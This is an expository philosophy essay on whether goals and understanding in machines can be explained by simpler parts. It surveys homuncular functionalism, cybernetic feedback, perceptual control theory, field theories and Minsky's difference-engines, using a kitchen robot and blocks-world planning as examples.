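# Goals and Understanding in Machines: How Far They Can Be Explained by Simpler Parts

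## What the question asks

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end), is the study of ends and goals, and of the related ideas of function and purpose. A goal is an outcome toward which a system's behaviour is directed, even if the system never reaches it. Behaviour is goal-directed when it happens because it tends to bring about such an outcome, though what "because" requires here is disputed. People have goals, and few would deny that dogs do too. Machines are harder to classify. Engineers often describe a missile or a robot as trying to do something, and this helps them predict its behaviour, yet each of its parts is a motor, a wire or a chip that is not trying to do anything.

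Someone asks a robot in a cluttered kitchen for a mug of water. It rolls round the table, pushes a cereal box aside, takes a mug from behind it, fills the mug at the tap and comes back. It is natural to say that the robot wanted the mug, and that it understood the room in terms of fetching one, with the box as an obstacle, the tap as a source of water and the newspaper on the counter as irrelevant. What would make either statement true? Motors turned and numbers in a memory changed. Wanting and understanding may consist in some arrangement of events like these, or they may be something further. It may also be that the robot has neither and the words are only a convenient way of talking.

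Another difficulty is that the mug arrives only after the rolling and reaching that its arrival is supposed to explain. Critics have long complained that teleology therefore makes the future act on the present. The philosopher Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks the complaint rests on a misunderstanding, because the outcome may never happen, and then there is no future event to act on the present. That seems right, so whatever makes the robot goal-directed has to be in place while the robot is still on its way.

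### Reducing, denying and leaving irreducible

A reductive explanation shows how parts that lack a property together produce something that has it. In a door lock, for example, no single pin can pick out the right key, since a pin only slides up and down and blocks the cylinder when it is at the wrong height. But five pins of different lengths in a row let the cylinder turn for one key and jam it for thousands of others. The lock does pick out its key, and the pins and springs explain how. A reductive explanation of the robot's goals would describe parts that have no goals and show that a machine put together from them in a certain way has a goal.

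The best-known attempt in twentieth-century philosophy of science to explain goals in simpler terms is Ernest Nagel's. It drew on the engineering of self-correcting machines, which Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues had used in 1943 to define purpose. Nagel held that biologists may go on talking about goals, but that a mechanical description could in principle replace such talk. Tugby takes this to mean that, if Nagel is right, the world is teleological only "with a small 't'". Perhaps so, but a description can be true even if another could replace it. For example, it is true that a lock distinguishes between keys, even though we can describe how it works in terms of pins and springs.

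Denying that goals exist is a different and much more drastic position. The ethologist David McFarland argued that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed people to believe otherwise. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces this view to McFarland's disbelief in any kind of mental representation, and compares it with Paul Churchland's eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory of the mind. On such a view, we only have to explain why people say the robot wants a mug, not how it comes to want one.

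Okasha takes seriously a milder doubt, that what unites the processes biologists call goal-directed may be a reaction in the observer. Biologists have used the term for a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the immune system's production of T cells, though the mechanisms have little in common. Psychologists have found that from an early age people see purpose where there is none, and scientists probably share this tendency.

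At the other end of the range, Tugby argues that goal-directedness is real and can't be captured without teleological terms, because in many cases it rests on powers that are themselves directed at ends. Nagel, McFarland and Tugby could agree about every movement and voltage in a robot and still disagree about whether it has a goal and what having one consists in.

### The regress objection

Suppose an engineer explains the robot's understanding of the kitchen by pointing to one component, a scene interpreter that takes in the camera image and understands it. This only moves the question from the robot to the component. If the component understands because it has an interpreter of its own, the same question arises about that interpreter, and so on without end. Such a component is traditionally called a homunculus, or little man. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, describes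 the usual idea of the self in these terms, as "a little person deep down there" who does the real mental work. Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, raises the problem against neuroscience, arguing that a homunculus that reads the signals arriving from the nerves needs a brain to read them with, and that brain needs a homunculus.

The standard answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave it in the 1970s and restated it in *Competition in the brain* (2008). In his account, a designer of intelligent programs begins with homunculi. The first plan for a program that answers questions in English is a flow chart of evaluators, rememberers and overseers, each with a job that sounds as though it needs a mind. The designer then breaks each homunculus into smaller, *less clever* ones, and repeats the step until they do nothing harder than pick the larger of two numbers. A worker with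 a job like that is one "who can be replaced by a machine".

For the robot, fetching a mug might divide into finding one, planning a route and closing the gripper. Finding a mug might in turn divide into marking edges in the image, joining them into outlines and comparing each outline with stored shapes. A circuit could mark an edge by subtracting the brightness of one point from that of its neighbour and sending a signal if the difference passes a fixed amount. The circuit would not need to understand kitchens or edges.

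William Lycan, who named the strategy homuncular functionalism, wrote that the members of the team must be "individually more specialized and less talented" than the whole. Figdor, who quotes him in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, writes that each part's ability must be different from the ability it helps to explain, and simpler, and that the division must continue until no remaining ability is mental.

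Figdor thinks these conditions are unnecessary. A planet rotates partly because the nuclei of its atoms rotate, and nobody objects that this explanation leads to a regress. Psychologists don't follow the conditions either. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto meant their model of learning, in which a system predicts what is coming, to apply both to whole animals and to the elements that make them up. Figdor thinks an explanation can repeat an ability at a lower level if scientists have an independent account of what the ability is, as the equations of angular momentum provide for rotation. On this view, the scene interpreter would be a bad explanation because nobody has said what its understanding is. The engineer would have to supply that account, and making the interpreter a little stupider would not help.

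Dennett's answer also has a weakness at its lowest level. He had identified the simple workers with neurons, but later decided that he had stopped too early, because neurons compete for energy and influence and so are more like small agents than clerks. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, object that if neurons themselves need describing in terms of aims, the levels reached by taking a person apart may not match those reached by building up from cells. Dennett replies that the mindless parts are still there, among the proteins inside the neuron. The robot avoids this problem because its circuits get power regardless of how well they perform, so they have nothing to compete for.

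Dennett's argument shows that the regress is avoidable, since an explanation of understanding *could* end in parts that understand nothing. This result is fairly modest, because it leaves open whether anyone can fill in the flow chart for a given ability without losing something important as the parts get simpler.

### What a goal is not

A goal is different from an endpoint, though the two are easy to confuse. If nobody plugs the robot in, every errand will eventually end with a flat battery, but that is not the robot's goal. Some goals have no endpoint. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps working after the room reaches that temperature, because its job is to keep the room there.

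A function is what a part or trait is for, as pumping blood is what a heart is for. Many things have functions but no goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have, and Tugby says much the same of coat pegs. Function and goal are more closely related in behaviour. Attracting mates, for example, seems to be both the function and the goal of a bird's dance.

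A behaviour's goal can still differ from its function, as Larry Wright argued in 1973 using freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. According to Wright, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the animal roughly constant, which can be tested with artificial lamps. Its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction and that light is the main cue, but he thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like escape from predators than a steady oxygen supply. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, a more recent study of sea life, supports him. It reports that drifting animals commonly stay below a certain level of light, moving as its depth shifts with sun, moon and cloud, and that their descent by day keeps them from being eaten.

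Wright also allowed that a function might be a consequence of the goal. Okasha is doubtful. If a behaviour achieves a goal and the goal in turn aids survival, one could equally well call achieving the goal the function. The plankton may be a less clear case than Okasha allows, since dim water is presumably part of what hides them. Even so, a lamp over a tank with no fish separates the goal from the function, because the animals still follow the light when they have nothing to escape from.

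A designer's purpose for a machine can also differ from what the machine's behaviour is directed toward. Tugby reports an example from Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener in which engineers build a complex weapon that reliably pursues targets they never intended. Suppose, similarly, that the kitchen robot's makers meant it to fetch mugs, but a fault in its training makes it go after any white cylinder, so it steers round chairs and opens cupboards to get at the salt cellar. Asking what the makers wanted would not reveal what this robot's behaviour is directed toward. Whether their purpose still has some claim to be the real one is a harder question.

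### Representation, policy and utility function

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. If the robot's memory places the mug on the second shelf and someone has since moved the mug, the memory is wrong. Tree rings vary with the tree's age but don't represent it in this sense, because a trunk with a ring missing has not made a mistake. Okasha stresses that representations need not be conscious, and that cognitive scientists routinely find them in subsystems that the organism knows nothing about.

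A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Engineers may write it down, or it may be implicit in how the machine works. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For a robot carrying a full mug, delivering it full might count for 10 and smashing it for −5. If the robot delivers the full mug 70 per cent of the time when it hurries and smashes it otherwise, hurrying has an average score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If going slowly raises the success rate to 95 per cent, the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. A robot that picks the action with the higher average therefore goes slowly. Another robot might contain only the rule "when carrying a full mug, go slowly", and no numbers. The two robots have the same policy in this example, but only the first contains a utility function.

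### Test cases and demands

Philosophers usually test accounts of goals on systems simpler than a kitchen robot. Okasha derives three requirements from the problems with accounts that define goals by outward behaviour, and these requirements apply to any other account too.

The account must exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The marble gets there from any side and returns if someone nudges it, so it has some of the marks that make the robot look purposeful. Most theorists still deny that it has a goal, because they think gravity and the shape of the bowl fully explain its motion. Tugby mentions a way to resist this demand, which is to say that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, since Nagel already held that systems can be more or less goal-directed. Anyone who says this must still explain what the robot has so much more of.

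The account must also specify *which* goal a system pursues. A thermostat turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm. Its goal could be to keep the room at 20 degrees or to keep its sensor at 20 degrees. Normally the two temperatures match, but a candle held under the sensor would keep the heating off while the room got cold. Similarly, a rat may press a lever to get food or out of a habit that no longer has anything to do with food, and its movements can look the same in both cases.

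The account must also allow for goals that a system never reaches. If a homing torpedo follows a decoy, its target was still the ship. The target may no longer even exist, as when a salmon swims toward the stream where it hatched and the stream has dried up. If a goal were simply the state in which behaviour reliably ends, this salmon would have no goal, or its goal would be to end up wherever it happens to stop.

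If a system can have a goal and fail to reach it, it is harder to say which goal it had. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. Nobody came, so no outcome settled whether he was crying for milk, play or a cuddle. If goals are patterns in outward behaviour, we cannot explain this uncertainty by the parents' ignorance, because it is hard to see what fact they didn't know.

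## Feedback toward a target

When a homing torpedo drifts off course, the sound of the ship reaches it from one side, and the torpedo turns until the sound is dead ahead. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives action that shrinks the gap. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that behaviour is teleological when negative feedback controls it. If they are right, a machine can have a goal once it has a sensor, a motor and a suitable connection between them, and none of those parts needs a goal of its own.

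The proposal came out of war work by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, who had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

### Clocks, torpedoes and frogs

To classify animals and machines together, Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignored what it is made of. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal; otherwise it is random. They took a goal to be a final condition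 in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they thought it useful all the same. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, yet its movement isn't aimed at any particular state. The hands pass through noon just as they pass through every other position. Someone can fire a gun at a target or at nothing, so reaching a target is no part of how a gun works. It *is* part of how a homing torpedo works, and for that reason they called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful. (The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that a torpedo only serves a purpose and does not have one.)

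They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change the movement while it is under way. The paper is not quite consistent here, because it says that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back" but also describes purposeful behaviour without it. A frog's strike at a fly ends before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles to alter it. Perhaps by needing a signal from the goal they meant only that the frog must see the fly beforehand, but seeing a target before moving does not correct errors in the movement. They resolve this by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback, so the frog's strike counts as purposeful but not teleological.

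Some feedback also involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second order of prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

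None of this requires the future to act on the present. The error that turns the torpedo is there when the torpedo turns.

### When correction makes things worse

A room is 4 degrees too cold, and its controller can both heat and cool. At each step the controller measures the error and removes a fraction *k* of it. An error *e* becomes (1 − *k*)*e* at the next step, and (1 − *k*)ⁿ*e* after *n* steps. Negative errors in the table mean the room is too warm.

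| *k* | Error at successive steps (degrees) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | closes in steadily |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | overshoots but closes in |
| 2 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | swings more and more widely |
| −0.5 | 4, 6, 9, 13.5 | runs away in one direction |

The error shrinks if *k* is between 0 and 2. In the last row, the controller cools a room that is already too cold, which is positive feedback. In the row above it, where *k* = 2.5, the controller always heats a cold room and cools a warm one, but each correction leaves the room further from its target.

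Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that something similar happens to people with disease of the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the patient makes larger and larger swings as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They found the likeness to a badly adjusted machine so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. In an arm, the size of the corrections need not be the only cause of the swings, because a correction that arrives late can push the hand the way it is already going.

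The patient is a good case for the feedback theory. The glass never reaches the mouth, but if the goal is what the corrections are computed from, the patient is still trying to drink and failing.

A steady disturbance causes another kind of failure. Suppose the room loses 1 degree between one step and the next. With *k* = 0.5, the error settles at 2 degrees, because the controller corrects half of it, 1 degree, and the room then loses 1 degree again. In general, the error settles at the loss divided by *k*, so a simple controller in a draughty room never quite reaches its target. Raising *k* brings the temperature closer to the target, but if *k* is too high, the temperature starts to swing.

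### Controlling what is sensed

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that a control system controls its input rather than its output. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a full mug over an uneven floor, with a tilt sensor in its gripper. Its wrist moves constantly in response to the bumps, while the sensor reading hardly changes. The robot is controlling the reading, and it moves its wrist in whatever way keeps the reading steady. Powers's theory, now known as perceptual control theory, extends this to living things. It holds that behaviour is what an organism does to keep its perceptions at values set inside it. He called such a value a reference signal, and wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

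He thought psychologists had missed this because of a diagram. Wiener had drawn a control loop with the reference signal coming in from the left, labelled "input". Engineers draw it this way because people set a machine's reference from outside. Psychologists took "input" to mean a stimulus, which left no place in the diagram for the organism's own purpose.

In Powers's basic experiment, a subject uses a stick to move a bar of light up and down a screen, trying to keep it level with a row of dots while a computer adds a hidden, slowly varying random disturbance. Practised subjects kept the bar level to within about 2 per cent of the full range, and the stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between stick and disturbance was normally above 0.99, although subjects could see the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. The correlation between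 stick and bar was normally below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the stimulus that best correlated with the response would therefore have rejected the bar, even though it was the only thing on the screen that the subject was responding to.

A related mistake, which Powers called a behavioural illusion, is to infer a mechanism from a regularity in behaviour. If a bird's eyes are fixed in its head, it will turn its head very precisely to follow a passing bug. This precision comes from the geometry of sight, though it looks like a finely calibrated response. Any bird that keeps the bug's image still on its retina must turn its head by exactly that angle, whatever happens in its brain. Powers confirmed the point by distorting the link between the stick and the bar. His subjects' movements changed to match, and most did not notice when the distortion was mild.

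These ideas lead to a test for what a system controls. The experimenter picks a variable, disturbs it, and calculates how much it would vary if the system did nothing to counter the disturbance. If it varies far less, the system is probably controlling it. In one version, a subject saw four bars with four separate disturbances, all moved by the same stick, and chose one to hold steady. The other three wandered, and the experimenter could identify the chosen bar from the statistics. Covering that bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering the others made no difference. Subjects could also hold steady the difference in height between two bars, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted sixteen such possibilities, all of which the stick affected all the time.

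The theory also makes predictions about animals. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet for every 10 lever presses and presses 20 times a minute, earning 2 pellets. If it is controlling its rate of food, giving it half a free pellet a minute should reduce its pressing to 15 times a minute, and giving it 2 should stop the pressing. Powers reports that animals do stop when free food reaches the rate they had been earning. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin has since defended the general view that organisms are collections of loops that control what they perceive.

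By this test, the thermostat's goal concerns the temperature of its sensor rather than that of the room. If a small candle keeps the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room, the heating lets the room fall to 17 degrees and holds it there, with the sensor at 20. The thermostat cancels disturbances to the sensor's temperature, and it cancels disturbances to the room's temperature only when they reach the sensor.

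This is a real gain, though some people won't like the answer, and it may be less definite than it looks. In an old thermostat, the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a contact. If someone leans on the strip, the contact will open at the wrong temperature. By the same reasoning, the thermostat is controlling the bend of the strip, even though people buy thermostats to control the temperature of a room.

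### Keeping the marble out

Philosophers who liked the feedback idea tried to define goal-directedness by the pattern of behaviour that feedback produces. R. B. Braithwaite stressed plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel added persistence, the ability to return to course after a disturbance. Okasha gives Nagel's example of the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. The kidneys excrete more water after a long drink and less on a hot day.

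The marble in the bowl has both properties. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude it because it supplies no energy of its own, which makes its behaviour passive. But they classed a bird's soaring flight as passive for much the same reason, and a bird that rides a rising current to get over a ridge surely has a goal. The source of the energy therefore seems to be the wrong criterion.

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added a condition that he called orthogonality, or independence, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be separate quantities that could occur in any combination if the system did not link them. A room at 16 degrees can have its heater on or off. In a house with a working thermostat, the heater's state depends on the temperature only because the thermostat links them. The marble fails this condition because once it is 2 centimetres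 up the side of a given bowl, gravity and the slope determine the force that pulls it back.

That does seem to distinguish the two cases, but it is hard to say what the difference has to do with goals. Once the thermostat is working, the temperature determines what the heater does about as firmly as the marble's position determines the pull on it. We could break the first link by cutting a wire, but we could also break the second by flattening the bowl. The condition therefore depends on first deciding which arrangements belong to the system and which to the laws of nature. Someone who already thinks the thermostat has a goal and the marble has none will divide them correctly, but it is less clear that the condition would help anyone who was unsure.

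Plasticity and persistence are also unreliable signs of a goal in people. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up at the first setback. Someone who sets out to fetch a mug, finds the cupboard empty and goes back to the sofa still had the goal of fetching a mug. We say so mostly because of what the person had in mind, rather than the pattern of their behaviour.

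### Which goal, and what if it isn't there?

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the 1943 paper almost line by line. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that there was little in the paper to which he did not "emphatically object". *Philosophy of Science* printed both in its October 1950 issue, followed by a rejoinder from Taylor.

Some of Taylor's objections are easy to meet. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object among moving ones is behaving, as a lamp post would be when cars go past. This is awkward but doesn't undermine the main claim, because a lamp post supplies no energy and so is excluded at the first division.

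Taylor's objection to the word "correlation" is more serious. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but it never defines correlation. Taylor wrote that, in the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, nearly everything reaches a correlation with nearly everything else. Even a clock, the standard example of a machine without a goal, reaches one with the sun every noon. Only the word "final" could then distinguish goals from other correlations, and Taylor objected to that word as well. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly assuming human purposes.

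Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with a thought experiment. A car is following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked whether our analysis of the car's behaviour would be very different if metal sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver. It surely wouldn't be if we only wanted to dodge the car, but Taylor had asked what makes it true that the car is after the man. If there is a driver, we can answer that the driver wants to hit him, and Taylor's own account in the rejoinder relied on desire and belief. Without a driver, the same swerves fit several descriptions. The car may be after this man, or after anyone in a dark coat, or it may be keeping a warm patch in the centre of its sensor. The thought experiment shows that the driver and the mechanism can behave alike, but not which of these goals the mechanism has.

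Experiments can narrow the choice. We could send the man off in a light coat and leave the dark one on a bench, which is in effect what Powers's test does. The test can separate two candidates whenever a disturbance affects one and not the other. But somebody has to think of the candidates first, and there will always be others that no disturbance so far has separated. The cardboard strip also tests what the system can sense, which behaviour alone does not settle.

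Goals that a system cannot reach are harder to explain. In the 1943 account, signals from the goal steer the behaviour. A salmon whose home stream has dried up gets no signals from the stream, and a torpedo chasing a decoy gets its signals from the decoy. The account implies that the salmon has no goal, and that the torpedo either has none or has the decoy as its goal and has made no mistake. Powers's theory can handle these cases better because its reference signal is inside the system and doesn't need to match anything outside. But Powers measures the reference by removing the disturbance and seeing where the controlled variable settles. The salmon's never settles, so this procedure cannot find the goal even though the theory allows the salmon to have one.

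Okasha concludes that attempts to define goals through a system's overt organisation have failed, because no version meets all the demands. A process's actual behaviour is compatible with many different goals. Considering what the system *would* do in other circumstances may help, he says, but he thinks it better to drop the "behaviorist pretence" and look inside, perhaps for an inner state that represents the goal. He is probably right that goals can't be defined through overt organisation, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is poor evidence of them, and formal measures of goal-directedness still rely on it.

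### A field that guides

The biologist Daniel McShea instead looks for the answer outside the system. In his view, persistence and plasticity are only symptoms, and we need to explain how anything achieves them. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger field, which directs it wherever it is. Sea turtles, for example, find the beach where they hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. The field is present wherever a current carries a turtle, so the turtle can get back on course.

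Evidence for the role of feedback comes from dung beetles. A beetle with a ball of dung has to roll it straight away from the pile before another beetle steals it. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, the beetles lost their way, while those that could see the Milky Way went straight. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, add that a beetle relying on a built-in map or a fixed sequence of steps would be lost the first time something knocked it off course. Similarly, a robot that crosses a kitchen on stored instructions with its camera off won't reach the mug if someone has moved a chair into its path.

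Fields in this sense include more than the ones physicists study. Caribou move away from mosquitoes, and Babcock and McShea treat the whole mosquito population as a field that pushes herds toward places with fewer insects. Fields can also lie inside an organism. When researchers cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, it grew a head at each end. It did so again after later cuts, though its genes had not changed.

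McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, places goal-directedness at intermediate degrees of freedom, where local forces make a thing wander and a larger field brings it back. His *Machine wanting* (2013) applies this to computers and argues that a machine running on pure logic will never want anything, because wants are physical things and no chain of reasoning can end in one. He allows that a standard computer might simulate the required nesting of a small part within a larger field, but suspects that hardware built with that nesting would work better.

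The field theory counts the marble as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl and a rock falling down a well both qualify, though only minimally, so the theory doesn't need an independence condition to exclude them. The rock does lack agency, however. Babcock and McShea explain this with two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried by a rip current and the other swimming off to escape some noisy children. Both are goal-directed, but only the second is acting as an agent, because the fields that govern the swimming, such as the brain state of wanting some quiet, are inside the swimmer.

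This position is consistent, and it explains something that the older definitions only described. Corrections require information about where the target is, which a mechanism sealed off from its surroundings cannot get. However, the theory mostly turns the problem of distinguishing the rock from the robot into a question about agency instead of goals. It also doesn't help with the torpedo and the decoy, because the sound field that guides the torpedo comes from the decoy, so the decoy would be the torpedo's goal.

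It explains least about which goal a system has. Babcock and McShea write that the magnetic field is the turtle's only source of information about the way to its beach. But two turtles that hatched on different beaches can start from the same patch of ocean, in the same magnetic field, and swim off in different directions. Each turtle can use the field to detect where it is, but its destination depends on something in the turtle.

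## A stored description of the wanted state

Each turtle may head toward its own beach because it stores a description of that beach. Biologists would have to find such a description in a turtle, but an engineer can write one into a machine's memory. Programs have worked from stored descriptions since the 1950s.

### The difference-engine

In 1957 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed a program called the General Problem Solver. Marvin Minsky based a theory of goals on it in his book *The Society of Mind*. In the section *Difference-Engines*, he says that a machine of this type, which he calls a difference-engine, must contain a description of a desired situation. It must also have parts that become active when the actual situation differs from the desired one in particular ways, and each part must tend to reduce the difference that activated it.

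Minsky (2005), in *Common Sense*, gives a simplified version of the procedure:

1. Compare the present situation with the description of the wanted one, and list the differences.
2. Pick the most serious difference.
3. Apply a technique designed to reduce differences of that kind.
4. If this makes things worse, go back and try another technique. Otherwise, start again from step 1.

The engine stops when the list is empty.

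Often the robot can't use the right technique yet. Suppose the kitchen robot's description is "full mug beside the person who asked". The mug is empty and stands behind a cereal box, and the robot ranks emptiness as the most serious difference. Its technique for emptiness is to hold the mug under the tap, which requires having the mug in the gripper. So "mug in gripper" becomes a subgoal, a second wanted situation, and the robot runs the same procedure on it. The box blocks the arm from grasping the mug, so "clear path to the mug" becomes another subgoal, which the robot achieves by pushing the box aside. It can then grasp the mug and fill it, and the only remaining difference is the mug's location.

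The ranking matters because a robot that put location first would deliver an empty mug, find that it was empty, and carry it back to the tap.

No part of this robot needs a goal of its own. The robot can compare situations by checking two lists line by line, and a table in memory can link each kind of difference to techniques for reducing it. Nobody had to tell the robot to move cereal boxes out of the way of mugs, because that subgoal came from a mismatch between what grasping requires and what the camera showed.

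Minsky sums up the machine's traits as aim, persistence and resourcefulness. The last two are close to the persistence and plasticity that Nagel looked for in behaviour, so Minsky's addition is the aim, which is the stored description. This description can be very short. Minsky counts a baby's control of its own temperature as a difference-engine, since a hot baby sweats and stretches out while a cold one shivers and curls up. Powers's reference signal could be a description containing a single number. A longer description lets the machine respond to different kinds of error. A thermostat's error varies only in size and direction, whereas an empty mug and a mug in the wrong room need different remedies.

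### Three blocks

Working on one difference at a time can go badly wrong. In a puzzle called the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The wanted situation is A on B and B on C. A robot hand can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, who made it famous, though *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) credits Allen Brown with proposing it.

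| What the hand works on first | Moves | Wanted relations in place after each move |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Neither is finished before the other begins | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 0, 1, 2 |

If the hand puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile, and the hand must take the pile apart to reach A.

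*Interacting Goals and Their Use* (Tate, 1975) showed how the planning programs of the time dealt with this. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson had published in 1971, produced the five-move plan and could not find a shorter one. Sussman's own program, HACKER, recorded the subgoals it had achieved and checked whether a later action would destroy one. It detected the clash and reversed the order, which led to another clash. It then let the action destroy the subgoal and produced the same plan as STRIPS.

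The three-move plan interleaves the steps of the two subgoals. Moving C to the table prepares for putting A on B, but B goes onto C before A moves. Tate's program, INTERPLAN, found this plan by using conflicts between the subgoals to reorder the steps. In the second row of the table, clearing A undoes the placing of B on C, so INTERPLAN moved the clearing of A before the placing of B. Bundy and Zimmer, in *AI2 Module 4 Tutorial 4*, note that examples like this led to partial-order planners, which can interleave the steps of different subgoals.

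In the blocks puzzle, acting in the wrong order only wastes moves. Tate mentions another case of interacting goals, swapping the values in two computer registers, where the damage can be permanent. Copying the first value into the second register erases the value that was there, and further attempts can't recover it.

The description itself isn't to blame. Gupta and Nau give a simple rule that solves the anomaly in three moves. If a block can go straight to its final place, with everything beneath it already right, move it there. If a block is in the wrong place and the goal doesn't require it to sit on another block, put it on the table. The rule moves C, then B, then A. It works from the same two wanted relations as STRIPS, but it pays attention to what has to be underneath what. (It doesn't make every pile easy. Gupta and Nau prove that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general,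 which means that no known method stays fast on every problem as the number of blocks grows. The trouble comes from a different kind of tangle, which the anomaly doesn't contain.)

Minsky considers this sort of case "a severe limitation" of the difference-engine. By itself, the engine can't plan several steps ahead, so it can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In the right-hand column of the table, putting B onto C achieves half the goal at once but leads to four extra moves. A machine can therefore have a goal without being good at reaching it. To be good at reaching it, the machine also needs some way to tell how one action will affect the next.

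The five-move plan also shows why it helps to examine what is stored in memory. On its third move the hand takes A off B, although A on B is half of what it is supposed to build. Someone who saw only the movements might reasonably conclude that the goal had changed, but the description in memory is unchanged.

### Trying and failing

A description can be stored in memory whether or not anything in the world matches it. The behavioural definitions lacked such a description. If a salmon stores a description of its home stream, the description survives when the stream dries up, and the salmon still has a goal, though it cannot reach it. Tugby's baby son, crying at night for milk or play or a cuddle, would also have had a definite goal if he had one of these in mind, even though his sleeping parents didn't know which.

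Whether a homing torpedo makes a mistake when it chases a decoy depends on its stored description. It does if the description is "enemy ship", but not if the description is only "the loudest propeller noise", because the decoy fits that. A stored description allows for error only if it includes more than the features that the decoy shares with the ship.

Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, define trying, succeeding and failing in terms of goals. Their theory is meant to describe how people ordinarily reason about goals, not how the brain works. An agent tries to bring about an outcome when it performs an action that is a subgoal of that outcome, and does so *because* it has that subgoal. The agent succeeds if its trying causes the outcome, and fails if it tries and the outcome doesn't occur.

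The wanted state can therefore come about by luck, which is neither success nor failure. Hobbs and Gordon describe a student who studies for the final exam, scores zero, and passes anyway because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. Similarly, if a guest brings the mug of water while the robot is still pushing the cereal box about, the robot can stop, but it hasn't succeeded in fetching anything.

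The account explains goals by means of descriptions. Descriptions are themselves representations, so a full reduction must also explain what makes a pattern in memory a description *of a mug*.

### Does a difference-engine really want anything?

In the *Intentions* section of his book, Minsky describes a block-stacking system called Builder. If someone takes away its blocks, Builder takes them back, and if someone knocks down its tower, it builds another. Builder only finds blocks and puts them on other blocks, and it contains nothing like a picture of a tower, even though its persistence makes it look as though it wants one. Minsky concludes that having a goal takes persistence together with "some image or description" of the wanted state. A difference-engine has both, so Minsky thinks there is little left to ask about whether it has a goal.

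People often feel that this account leaves something out, such as the pleasure of success or the misery of failure. Minsky replies that these feelings come from interactions among the many processes involved in pursuing a goal, and aren't part of the goal itself. He admits that no single scheme covers everything people mean by wanting. He also distinguishes a description that is merely stored in memory from an active goal, which exists only while some process is working to make the world fit the description. This distinction accounts for the person who finds the cupboard empty and goes back to the sofa. That person had an active goal until the search stopped, however briefly it lasted.

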